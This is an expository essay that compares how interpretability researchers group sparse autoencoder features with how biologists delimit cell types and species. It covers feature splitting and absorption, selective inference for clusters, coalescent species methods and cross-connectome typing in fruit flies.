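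Lumping has also misled researchers who study somatostatin cells. More than 560 studies have used a mouse strain that lets researchers label or control all of these cells together, and Agmon and Barth believe the strain's popularity delayed recognition of the differences among them. In at least one case, separate sets of somatostatin cells had opposing roles in behavior, which an experiment that activated them all together would have missed.

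### What a larger dictionary adds

Interpretability researchers can run a cleaner experiment because they can train SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared the features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, across SAEs of different sizes. The SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

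Of the three features, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it fired on decoded into readable text. At least part of this division mattered to the model's predictions. The digit feature did little to raise the probability that the next token would be another digit, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two neighboring digits into one token.

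Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller SAEs return a coarser summary of those features. If so, the choice of size would matter less than it seems. They also noticed that features at one size could both split and merge to form those at the next, so the features did not form a tree. A cell taxonomy cannot show this pattern because its levels are nested.

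Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs approach a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and also used two public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

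To test completeness, they used SAE stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An SAE reconstructs activations by adding up its active features, so a researcher can add one more feature to the sum and see whether the reconstruction error falls or rises. If it falls, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If it rises, the sum now counts some information twice, and the new feature should be added only if the features it overlaps with are removed.

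Trying every combination would take too long, so the team used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their closest match in the smaller SAE scored below 0.7. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. By this rule, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature SAE were novel compared with the 768-feature SAE, and adding them reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar feature. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and doubling the size added many new features as well as subdividing existing ones.

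Some of the remaining features each resembled several features of the smaller SAE, which simple splitting would not explain. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine features can instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", which is narrower than "blue" but no more basic. Only one feature then needs to be active at a time, which the sparsity penalty favors.

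Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which treats the feature directions of one SAE as its data. Their meta-SAE rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a large SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, using about four for each. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE.

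Leask and colleagues concluded that larger SAEs do not converge on canonical units, and they advised researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Their evidence against atomicity is weaker than their evidence against completeness. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain much more than Germany, science and fame. Still, even if the label "Einstein" correctly describes when that feature fires, the network may not represent Einstein as a separate item.

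### Broad features with holes

A finer dictionary can also damage the broad features that remain in it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a property that is easy to check. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter directly from the model's activations. Then they looked for the SAE feature that detected the same letter.

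In one SAE, feature 6510 looked like a feature for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. But it did not fire on "short", a word the model could spell and the probe classified correctly. Feature 1085 fired instead, as it did on "SHORT" and other variants.

Feature 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a component along the probe's S direction about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "S" to the activations. Switching it off changed the model's answer for "short" far more than switching off any other feature. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the S component from feature 1085. The SAE had included "starts with S" in its feature for "short", which let it describe the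 word with one active feature instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues counted a case of absorption when every feature for a letter missed a word that the probe got right, and one other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger or sparser SAEs. They think their count is too low because it leaves out words where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature fires only weakly.

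Some features split without leaving any cases uncovered. Another SAE had one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L", and together they covered what a single feature would. Chanin and colleagues counted a split of this kind when adding another feature to a classifier raised its F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after looking at examples. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later paper on SAEs with hierarchical features, uses the same threshold. The reported number of splits therefore depends on a cutoff, as the number of cell clusters does.

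A feature for "starts with S" that does not activate on "short" resembles a taxon that leaves out some descendants of its common ancestor. Traditional classifications group lizards, turtles and crocodiles as reptiles and put birds in a separate class, although crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Birds share the reptiles' common ancestor, much as feature 1085 contains the S direction, but they are not called reptiles.

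Systematists who classify strictly by descent reject such groups. Others can reply that reptiles without birds still share many traits, including a dependence on outside heat, so the group supports predictions. That defense doesn't work for the S feature, because "short" starts with S just like the words on which the feature does fire. Zoologists also know that birds are missing from the reptiles, whereas a labeler who reads only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can't tell which words it misses.

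### Many features on one curve

Networks also have continua. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colors and days of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from one typical value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's outputs also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the whole curve.

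Each SAE feature is a single straight direction, so an SAE needs several features to cover a curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. In SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature fired on its own part of the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as features were added, until there were dozens. Nothing in the data fixed the number of pieces, as in the example of the gene that varies from 0 to 60.

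An SAE could waste much of a large dictionary by using many features to represent a single curve. In a simulation with one very common curve and many rarer things to represent, Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE with 100 million features would do best to use nearly all of them on the curve, representing only 3 million different things. They could not say whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features early on. If real activations look like that, the problem may be minor.

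Bhalla and colleagues found that the features in Llama covered stretches of different lengths and overlapped, and that some stretches had several redundant features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives temperature as an example. One feature, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the curve, and another for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but someone who read them separately would not learn that the network has a single temperature scale.

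Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend looking for groups of features whose firing depends on one another, and interpreting each group as a whole. Harris and colleagues similarly described a neuron by its position on a continuous variable as well as by its cluster. For features on such a curve, the natural unit is the curve itself, so neither a lumper's list nor a splitter's list would describe them well.

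### The case for stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend something close to the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues had conjectured. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few items, which they call atoms, from one long, fixed list, or dictionary. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer features at a time. A dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least twice as many at a time.

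Real SAEs are much too small to hold every atom. The paper's "recovery principle" is that they nevertheless learn the most common ones, and that larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. To state it exactly, rank the atoms from most to least common and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. An SAE with m features is certain to recover atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), where T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

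M is the number of atoms, and C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms left over if the SAE kept the m most common. An atom is therefore safe if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of the atoms the SAE has no room for.

The guarantee is modest. If frequencies fall off as 1/i², T(m) falls off as roughly 1/m, and the formula covers about the first √(m/C) atoms. For an SAE with 10,000 features, that is about 100 atoms even with C as low as 1. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the designer has allowed the right number of active features, and that no atom always or almost always occurs with some other atom. A second theorem covers the case where a narrow atom always occurs with a broader one, and it predicts that a large enough SAE will have features for both.

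Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of the features for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. In the 32,768-feature SAEs, the shares were 49% and 39%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was never above 15%.

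They also tested whether broad features that disappear would come back, using words that begin with "a". In an SAE with 512 features, one feature detected at least 88% of the words in each of four groups: those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent detected only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words, and narrower features detected the rest. With 131,072 features, a single feature again detected at least 93% of the words in every group, and the narrower features remained.

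Something other than dictionary size may have brought the broad feature back. Peng and colleagues had set k, the number of features active at once, to 32 in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest. When they raised k to 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from forcing an SAE to use too few features at a time, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs show more absorption.

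The larger SAEs had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a growing number of narrow ones. When Peng and colleagues sorted the same texts with k-means, the clusters became smaller as their number rose, because each text can belong to only one. Cell clusters also cannot stay broad as narrower ones are added, since each cell is assigned to a single cluster.

These results seem to contradict those of Leask and colleagues, but the two teams studied different things and asked different questions.

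| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Activations inside GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B | One embedding per text from two embedding models |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 (GPT-2); 16,384 and 32,768 (Gemma) | 512 to 131,072 |
| Features active at once | About 35 to 44 on average | 32, rising to 128 in the largest |
| Matching rule | Cosine of 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma); a feature may match several | Cosine of 0.7; one-to-one |
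| Question | Which features of a larger SAE are new? | Which features of a smaller SAE recur in every larger one? |

The findings agree on completeness. Of the small SAE's 4,096 features, 2,974 (73%) persisted, which is about 2% of the large SAE's 131,072. A large SAE can therefore keep most of a small one's features even though almost all of its own are new, as the recovery principle predicts.

The teams disagree about which features are basic. Leask and colleagues broke the features of a large SAE into a smaller set of pieces, while Peng and colleagues took the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and described those of smaller SAEs as mixtures of them. Writing one set of features as sums of the other does not show which set is more basic. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts features like "Einstein" in an SAE that is too sparse, and Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2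 stayed at around 40 active features while their size grew 128-fold. Training a meta-SAE on Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary would be a good test, since atoms should not split into a few interpretable pieces. Repeating the size comparison inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step, would also help.

The 70% figure also depends on what counts as a match. The "a" feature in the 2,048-feature SAE pointed in almost the same direction as the one in the largest SAE, so comparing directions would match them, even though the smaller SAE's feature did not fire on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. When Peng and colleagues instead compared when features fired, 60% and 66% of the 4,096 persisted. When they compared directions but gave the 4,096-feature SAEs a k of 128, 59% and 64% persisted. Most of the features persisted in every comparison, but fewer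 than 70% did in these two.

Features that lie along a curve could also inflate the overlap. A cosine threshold of 0.7 matches features up to about 45 degrees apart, so if 24 features were evenly spaced around a circle, each would match six of its neighbors. Peng and colleagues checked for this by discarding every pair in which either feature had another possible partner. The overlap between SAEs trained on different texts barely changed, at 25 to 57%, so this kind of crowding does not explain it.

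Common features were the most likely to persist. In SAEs with 16,384 features or more, a randomly chosen persistent feature is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time. The overall persistence rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular label. For example, a feature labeled "deception" that fires on very few texts is probably much less likely than average to persist when the dictionary size changes.

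## Evidence from tests where the right grouping is known

A group that appears at every resolution could still be an artifact if every setting shares the same flaw. Researchers can check for this by running a method on data whose right grouping they know. They may know it because they simulated the data, proved what the method must return, or chose data that contain only one group.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

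After clustering cells, biologists often test whether the clusters differ in the activity of particular genes. A significant result does not by itself confirm the clusters, because the algorithm grouped the cells to make the clusters different.

Suppose 200 numbers are drawn from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then split at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, a difference of about 1.6. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.6. A t-test divides the difference by its standard error, 0.6 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.085, which gives a t of about 19. Anything above 2 usually counts as significant, so the halves look like two distinct groups even though all the numbers came from one. A larger sample makes the error worse. With 800 numbers, the halves still differ by about 1.6, but the standard error is half as large, so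 t rises to about 37.

Holding back some of the data does not help. If the analyst finds the median of 100 numbers and uses it to split another 100, the means of the new halves also differ by about 1.6, and t is about 13. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, ran the equivalent experiment on simulated points from a single group. They clustered some of the points, then assigned the rest to the nearest cluster and tested only those. The test still found false differences far too often, because the held-back points were grouped by their own values, even though they had no influence on the boundaries.

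The practice is still common. Chen and Witten report that Seurat, a leading program for single-cell data, ran such tests with only a note that users should interpret the p-values cautiously. In *Cytocipher determines significantly different populations of cells in single-cell RNA-seq data*, Balderson, Piper and colleagues (2023) describe a program that starts with too many clusters and merges any pair whose scores do not differ significantly in a t-test. The scores are based on genes that the program picked because they were more active in one cluster than in the rest. The team tuned the program on blood cells of known types, so its merging may work well in practice, but its p-values have the same flaw.

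### Allowing for how the clusters were chosen

It is fairer to compare this result with what the same procedure gives for a single group. If many samples of 200 were drawn from one bell curve and each was cut at its median, the means of the two halves would nearly always differ by 1.5 to 1.7 times the sample's standard deviation, so a difference of 1.6 is unremarkable. Two tight groups of equal size, set far apart, would differ by nearly 2 standard deviations.

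Selective inference builds this kind of comparison into the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. It considers only datasets from which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters. In an example from Chen and Witten, the centers of two clusters are 4.37 apart. When they shifted the clusters closer together and farther apart, k-means returned the same clusters only at distances above 3.59. The selective test therefore calculates how rare a distance of at least 4.37 is among only those distances above 3.59 that noise could produce. Such a distance is much less surprising there than among all the distances that noise could produce, which is the comparison a naive test makes.

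Chen and Witten's method requires knowing the amount of noise and assumes that it is the same in every direction, which is unrealistic for genes that rise and fall together. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, October 2026) removed this requirement. Its test rearranges the cells in thousands of ways that preserve both the average of the cells in the two clusters and the way their measurements vary together. It keeps only the arrangements from which the algorithm returns the same two clusters. The p-value depends on where the separation in the real data ranks among the separations in these arrangements. In simulations with a single group, the naive test reported a difference 85 to 100% of the time, while the new test did so at the intended rate of 5%.

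Chen and Gao also applied the selective test to mouse brain cells that an earlier study had labeled. In a mixture of 60 interneurons, 60 pyramidal cells from CA1 and 60 oligodendrocytes, which are supporting cells, clustering recovered the three types almost perfectly. The selective test found every difference significant, with p-values of 0.003 or less. As a null case, they took 60 cells from a single subclass of pyramidal cell, CA1Pyr2, which the algorithm divided into clusters of 20 and 40. The p-value for the difference was 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ with the naive test and 0.76 with the selective test. With 180 cells of the same subclass, the algorithm returned three clusters and the naive p-values were below 10⁻²⁰, but the selective test again found no significant difference.

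Tripling the sample produced an extra cluster and stronger naive evidence for it, which is a reason for caution about the rising cluster counts in brain surveys. But the 60 cells in the null set count as one group only because the earlier study gave them one label, and they could differ in some way that it missed. A high selective p-value is also weak evidence that two clusters are the same. A faster version of the test gave a p-value of 0.97 when comparing interneurons with CA1 pyramidal cells, which are certainly different types.

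A selective p-value can be low even when there is no gap between the clusters. The null hypothesis is that all the cells in both clusters vary around one shared average. Cells spread along a smooth gradient violate this, so with enough cells the test should reject it wherever the algorithm cuts the gradient. Biologists who want to claim a discrete type therefore also need a measure of how much the two clusters blend into each other, such as the d′ of Harris and colleagues.

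The test of Chen and Gao also assumes that the measurements follow bell curves, which raw RNA counts do not. Dharamshi, Zou and Witten (2026), in *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*, avoid this assumption by making two copies of the data, adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. They use one copy to choose the clusters, then use it to predict the other copy on the assumption that the clusters do not really differ. Any relationship left over after subtracting this prediction is evidence of a real difference.

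### Populations or species

When a biologist splits a single bell curve into two groups, the groups are not real. The DNA methods that systematists use to find species can make a different error, which is to pick out groups that are real but are not species.

Many of these methods rely on the multispecies coalescent. Any two copies of a gene descend from a single earlier copy. Going back in time, their lines of descent meet, or "coalesce", after 2N generations on average in a population of N individuals that mate at random. If the copies come from two populations that stopped interbreeding T generations ago, the lines meet at least T generations back. The multispecies coalescent uses these facts to calculate how probable each family tree of gene copies is, given a history of population sizes and splits. Researchers can estimate that history by fitting the model to many stretches of DNA, called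 loci. The program BPP also compares a model with one population to a model with two, and users often treat the two populations as two species.

In 2017 Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles tested BPP on simulated data in which populations split first and some later became species at random times. BPP sometimes returned the populations instead of the species. Leaché, Zhu and colleagues, a team that included BPP's developers, confirmed and explained the result in *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (2018). Becoming a species changed nothing in the simulated DNA. The same sequences were equally probable whichever populations counted as species, so no method could have told species from populations using sequences alone.

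Leaché and colleagues objected that the simulation was unrealistic because it could turn a population into a new species in a single generation, however recently the population had split off. In *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021) reply that the problem does not depend on a particular model of speciation. Whenever something restricts interbreeding within a species, the multispecies coalescent will detect the resulting populations, and a user who equates them with species will count too many species.

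Calculations by Leaché and colleagues support this reply and show why more data makes the problem worse. They simulated two populations that had split but still exchanged 10 migrants per generation in each direction, enough to make them one species under any definition. They took one gene copy from each population. At 62.75% of loci, the two copies had a common ancestor more recent than the split. If both copies had come from the same population, the figure would have been 63.21%. This difference of about half a percentage point can't be detected with 100 loci, but it can be with a large enough number.

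Both of BPP's models were wrong about these populations, since one assumed complete mixing and the other complete isolation. The two-population model was slightly less wrong, as it fitted best with a split about one-thirtieth as old as the real one rather than with no split. The probability that BPP assigns to this model therefore approaches 100% as the number of loci grows. Adding migration does not fix this, because the two-population model is then exactly right, and only populations that mix completely would reliably count as one.

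*Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation Under the Multispecies Coalescent Model with Migration* (Kornai, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) lists cases in which this seems to have happened. In a study of 48 populations of a Cretan land snail, shell shape and other visible traits suggested 3 to 9 species, while BPP suggested 45 to 48. Other researchers drew five arbitrary lines between western and eastern milksnakes in North America, and BPP supported all five as species boundaries. As with the bell curve, the researchers chose where to cut, but snakes from opposite ends of the range may really differ.

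Distance alone can produce such differences because animals tend to mate near where they were born. Hancock, Lehmberg and Blackmon (*Phylogenetics in space*, 2022) criticize models that assume animals in a population mate at random. They cite a calculation that a population spread evenly over an area behaves as if mating were random only if each animal has more than about 1,000 neighbors within mating distance. An estimate for one mosquito species is 268 neighbors. In their simulations, this spatial structure also produced patterns in gene trees that biologists usually take as evidence of interbreeding between species, although no interbreeding had occurred.

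### Deciding how much difference is enough

If large samples will always reveal some difference, systematists have to decide how large a difference makes two species. One proposal is the genealogical divergence index, or gdi. Take two gene copies from population A and one from population B, and let P be the probability that the two from A are each other's closest relatives. P is 1/3 if the populations mix freely and close to 1 if they have been apart for a very long time. The index rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

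gdi = (3P − 1)/2

If the populations have not interbred since the split, this equals 1 − e^(−T/2N), where T is the number of generations since the split and N is the size of population A. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.2 means one species, a value above 0.7 means two, and anything between is ambiguous. For a population of 10,000, the value is ambiguous from about 4,500 to about 24,000 generations after the split.

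Sukumaran and colleagues object that these thresholds come from a limited set of earlier studies and have no basis in biological theory. The index also depends heavily on population size. For example, if population A has 2,000 members, population B has 50,000, and they separated 10,000 generations ago, the gdi is 0.92 when calculated from A and 0.10 when calculated from B. Under the thresholds, the first value makes them two species and the second makes them one. This difference may have nothing to do with speciation, since a small population becomes genetically uniform sooner than a large one.

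Kornai and colleagues applied the gdi to giraffes, which earlier researchers had divided into one to six species. They used DNA from 66 giraffes in five populations and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, which others had recommended for animals. Their merge rule started with five species and joined two only if the gdi was below 0.3, which left all five. Their split rule started with one species and divided a species only if the gdi was above 0.7, which gave three. Both rules made the eastern and southern giraffes separate species, but the merge rule kept the three northern populations as three species and the split rule kept them as one.

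The two answers differ mainly because their thresholds differ. A splitter and a lumper could accept the same gdi values and still disagree about northern giraffes, because they start from different assumptions and each requires strong evidence to abandon their own. But the index does limit the disagreement. An earlier analysis with BPP had supported seven species of milksnake, whereas the merge rule gave three and the split rule one. The merge rule also rejected all five arbitrary boundaries. For a North American sunfish with six subspecies, both rules gave a single species.

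Sukumaran and colleagues prefer to include speciation in the model. Their program, DELINEATE, starts from a tree of populations and assumes that each population becomes a separate species at a constant rate, σ. The probability that this has not happened along a branch of length t is e^(−σt). If the branches between two populations add up to 2 million years, the chance that they are still one species is 37% when σ is 0.5 per million years and 14% when it is 1.

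A taxonomist can't get σ from the DNA, so they have to supply it or give examples of populations whose species are already known. The examples must include at least one pair from the same species, or DELINEATE would split everything, and at least one pair from different species, or it would estimate σ as zero and lump everything. The program therefore applies the taxonomist's idea of a species consistently to new cases and attaches probabilities to the results, but it can't show that the idea was right.

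Methods based on the coalescent can lump species as well as split them. Hausdorf (2025), in *Species Delimitation Using Genomic Data*, compared three methods on mosquitoes, fruit flies, butterflies and Darwin's finches, which current classifications divide into 34 species in total. Two coalescent methods found about 56 and 79 species on average. The third method, structure, identifies groups that mate at random, allowing for mixed ancestry, and found 30. It placed 83% of the animals with their current species, compared with 42% and 44% for the coalescent methods. One of the coalescent methods split the 9 species of fruit fly into about 30 but usually lumped all 16 of the finches into one. It assumes that species don't interbreed after they separate, so species that exchange many genes can look like a single species.

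Current classifications are a weaker standard than a simulation because they may be wrong, and Hausdorf suggests changes to some of them. With those changes, the share of species that structure recovered exactly rises from 52% to 69%. Since he based the changes partly on the output of structure, the higher figure is not independent evidence that the method works.

### What the best sparse dictionary does to a hierarchy

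For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a mathematician can specify what a network represents and work out which dictionary would have the lowest loss. Suppose a network represents every dog by moving its activations one unit along a "dog" direction. For a labrador, it also moves them one unit along a "labrador" direction at right angles to the first. An SAE with exactly these two features would describe a labrador using each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2.

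If the SAE's labrador feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can describe a labrador perfectly on its own at a strength of about 1.41, because the diagonal of a square with sides of 1 is √2 long. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the sparsity penalty for labradors is 29% lower, and the "dog" feature no longer fires on them. This is feature absorption, and it occurs even though the network in the example has a "dog" direction that applies to every dog.

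*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this result for the standard penalty. In the best dictionary, no feature fires only when another feature is firing, unless the two point in the same direction. A "labrador" feature that fires only on some of the inputs where "dog" fires breaks this rule. Splitting avoids the conflict by replacing the "dog" feature with one for each breed, and absorption avoids it by limiting the "dog" feature to dogs whose breed has no feature of its own. The lack of a hierarchy among an SAE's features is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks one.

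The result depends on the penalty, which a top-k SAE does not have. A top-k SAE that can use two features for a labrador gains nothing by combining them. This may explain why Peng and colleagues, whose recovery principle concerns top-k SAEs, saw a broad feature regain its missing cases when they allowed more features to be active at once.

Dorrell also trained small dictionaries on synthetic data to check the theory. When two variables were independent and rarely active, a dictionary with two features recovered both. It also recovered two strongly correlated variables, as long as they switched on and off together. It mixed variables up when at least one was always active and their directions were similar. The theory had predicted each of these results, so finding the right features depends on when the variables occur as well as on whether the network represents them.

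An SAE can give a single variable two features, one for each end of its scale, because standard SAE features can't take negative values. Dorrell proves that, when the penalty is very small, a variable gets one feature if it is above its minimum less than half the time, and two features pointing in opposite directions if it is above its minimum more than half the time.

The theory also implies that, with unlimited room, no dictionary has a lower loss than one with a separate feature for every direction in which data points lie. This is because one feature pointing straight at an activation can describe it with less total strength than two features together. Splitting therefore stops early only if the data lie along a few lines. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with room for 30 features on points arranged in a cross, only four fired, one for each arm. Continued splitting in a language model's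 SAE could thus mean that the activations vary in many directions, without each new feature being a separate variable in the network.

Dorrell's proofs describe the best possible dictionary, which a real SAE may not reach. He checked one SAE, trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, and it came close. Among 3,700 of its features, no pair broke the rule on the kind of English web text used in training, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that fires on islands and beaches in web text fires inside nested indentation in code, so a label that is accurate for one kind of text can be wrong for another.

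### A null control for a label

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control for testing labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had another language model label the features and measured how well the labels predicted when the features fired. The scores were similar to those for trained models.

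The labels could still have been right. A random network's activations depend on the words in the text it receives. If a feature fires only on the word "river", "river" is a good label for it, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. A high score therefore shows that a label fits the feature's activations, but not that the network learned the concept.

For a label such as "deception", the control has to account for how the researcher found the feature. Suppose she searches a dictionary of 131,072 features for one that fires on eight deceptive passages and not on eight honest ones. If a coin toss decided whether each feature fired on each passage, each feature would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of sorting all 16 correctly, and she should expect to find two such features. Real features fire much less often, but a search of a large dictionary will still find some that fit a small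 set of passages by chance.

Testing the feature on new passages solves this part of the problem, because people can decide which passages are deceptive without looking at the feature. If the feature sorts the new passages as well as it sorted the original ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. Holding back data did not solve the problem for clusters, because a cell's own measurements determine its cluster.

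The researcher should also repeat the whole search on random networks, with the same text, SAE settings and passages. For example, she could take the best "deception" feature from each of 19 random networks and score them all on new passages. If training made no difference, the trained network's feature would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. She must use the best feature from each random network because the feature she labeled was also the best of many.

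Beating the random networks would show that training mattered, but not that the feature represents deception. The feature could reflect a real distinction other than deception, just as populations can be distinct without being separate species. A trained network also learns about crime stories, accusations and false statements, which all tend to occur with deception. The control passages should therefore include honest accounts of a crime, true accusations of lying, and mistakes made in good faith. If the feature fires on honest mistakes as often as on lies, "false statement" would be a better label.

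Two labels from the same dictionary may also name different parts of one scale. Hausdorf checks for something similar in species by testing whether two groups differ genetically by more than the geographic distance between them would predict. For features labeled "white lies" and "fraud", a researcher could have people rate how serious each lie is and test whether the features distinguish anything beyond seriousness. If they don't, a single label for the scale would be more accurate than two.

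None of these controls can establish which variables a real network uses. Synthetic data are usually built from fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that recovers every direction could still fail on a network that represents variables differently. A random network lacks learned variables, but it doesn't show which ones training adds. The controls also rule out only the explanations that researchers thought to test. Someone who checked the "islands and beaches" feature only on web text would not have learned that it also fires on indented code.

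## Evidence from repeating the classification

If a group reflects something real, researchers should find it again when they repeat the classification. Neuroscientists can repeat it with another animal, and interpretability researchers can train another SAE from a new seed. A cell type found in one fly but not in another may really vary between animals, since their brains differ. SAEs with different seeds are usually trained on the same network, so a feature that appears in only one of them is a result of how they were trained.

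### One fly brain against another

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the connections between them. The hemibrain, the first large connectome of an adult fruit fly, covers about half of one female's brain. Its makers sorted the neurons into 5,235 types by shape. About 90% of these types were new, and the evidence for them came from one side of one animal's brain.

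Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each cell type as a prediction that similar neurons would appear in another fly. They aligned the hemibrain with FlyWire, a connectome of a second female's whole brain with 139,255 neurons. They then scored how closely neurons matched in shape and reviewed the candidate matches by eye. From a sample, they estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a very similar neuron in FlyWire.

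The types were harder to find again than the individual neurons. The team found 2,920 of them (56%) without ambiguity and another 664 (13%) only after merging or splitting them. They could not find the other 1,651 (32%). Some neurons were hard to match because the hemibrain's edge had cut them off, but this did not seem to be the main cause. Often several similar types lay side by side. A FlyWire neuron would match two of them, one of those would also match another neuron, and so on, with no obvious boundary between types. The team concluded that most of the missing types are not consistent from one animal to the next, though closer inspection might recover some. The hemibrain's makers had also split some types further by their connections, and the team found only 14% of the 640 types that resulted.

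The hemibrain's makers chose to split when in doubt, reasoning that types could be merged later. Schlegel and colleagues, who had worked on the hemibrain, now think this was a mistake. With only one brain, even an expert can struggle to tell differences that all flies share from quirks of the individual. Suppose the real types are neurons 1 to 4 and neurons 5 to 8, but a splitter has grouped them as 1 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 8. Merging these groups cannot recover the real types, because neurons 4 and 5 belong to different types but are already in the same group.

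Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed defining a cell type as a group of neurons that each resemble the same group in another brain more closely than any other neuron in their own brain. To apply this definition, they clustered neurons from three hemispheres (one from the hemibrain and two from FlyWire) in a single tree, then took the smallest clusters that contained neurons from all three hemispheres in roughly equal numbers. This rule determines where to cut the tree, which the analyst normally has to choose.

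The rule can split types as well as merge them. The hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons in each hemisphere, all similar in shape. Clustering by connections divided them into two groups, each with equal numbers from every hemisphere, so the team split the type. Elsewhere the rule mostly merged types. The team retyped 897 neurons in a part of the brain that flies use for navigation and got 114 types, compared with 146 in the hemibrain. Of the 114 types, 44% matched a single hemibrain type, 23% were simple splits or mergers, and 33% recombined neurons from several types.

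The team also proposed new types for regions outside the hemibrain, using only the two sides of FlyWire. To check how reliable such types are, they applied the same procedure to neurons that the hemibrain does include, then added the hemibrain as a third hemisphere. About 70% of the types stayed the same or needed only minor changes. Variation can be correlated between the two sides of one brain, so the team recommends using at least three hemispheres from more than one animal. Researchers can now also test types against the complete male nervous system that Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, though some types may differ between the sexes.

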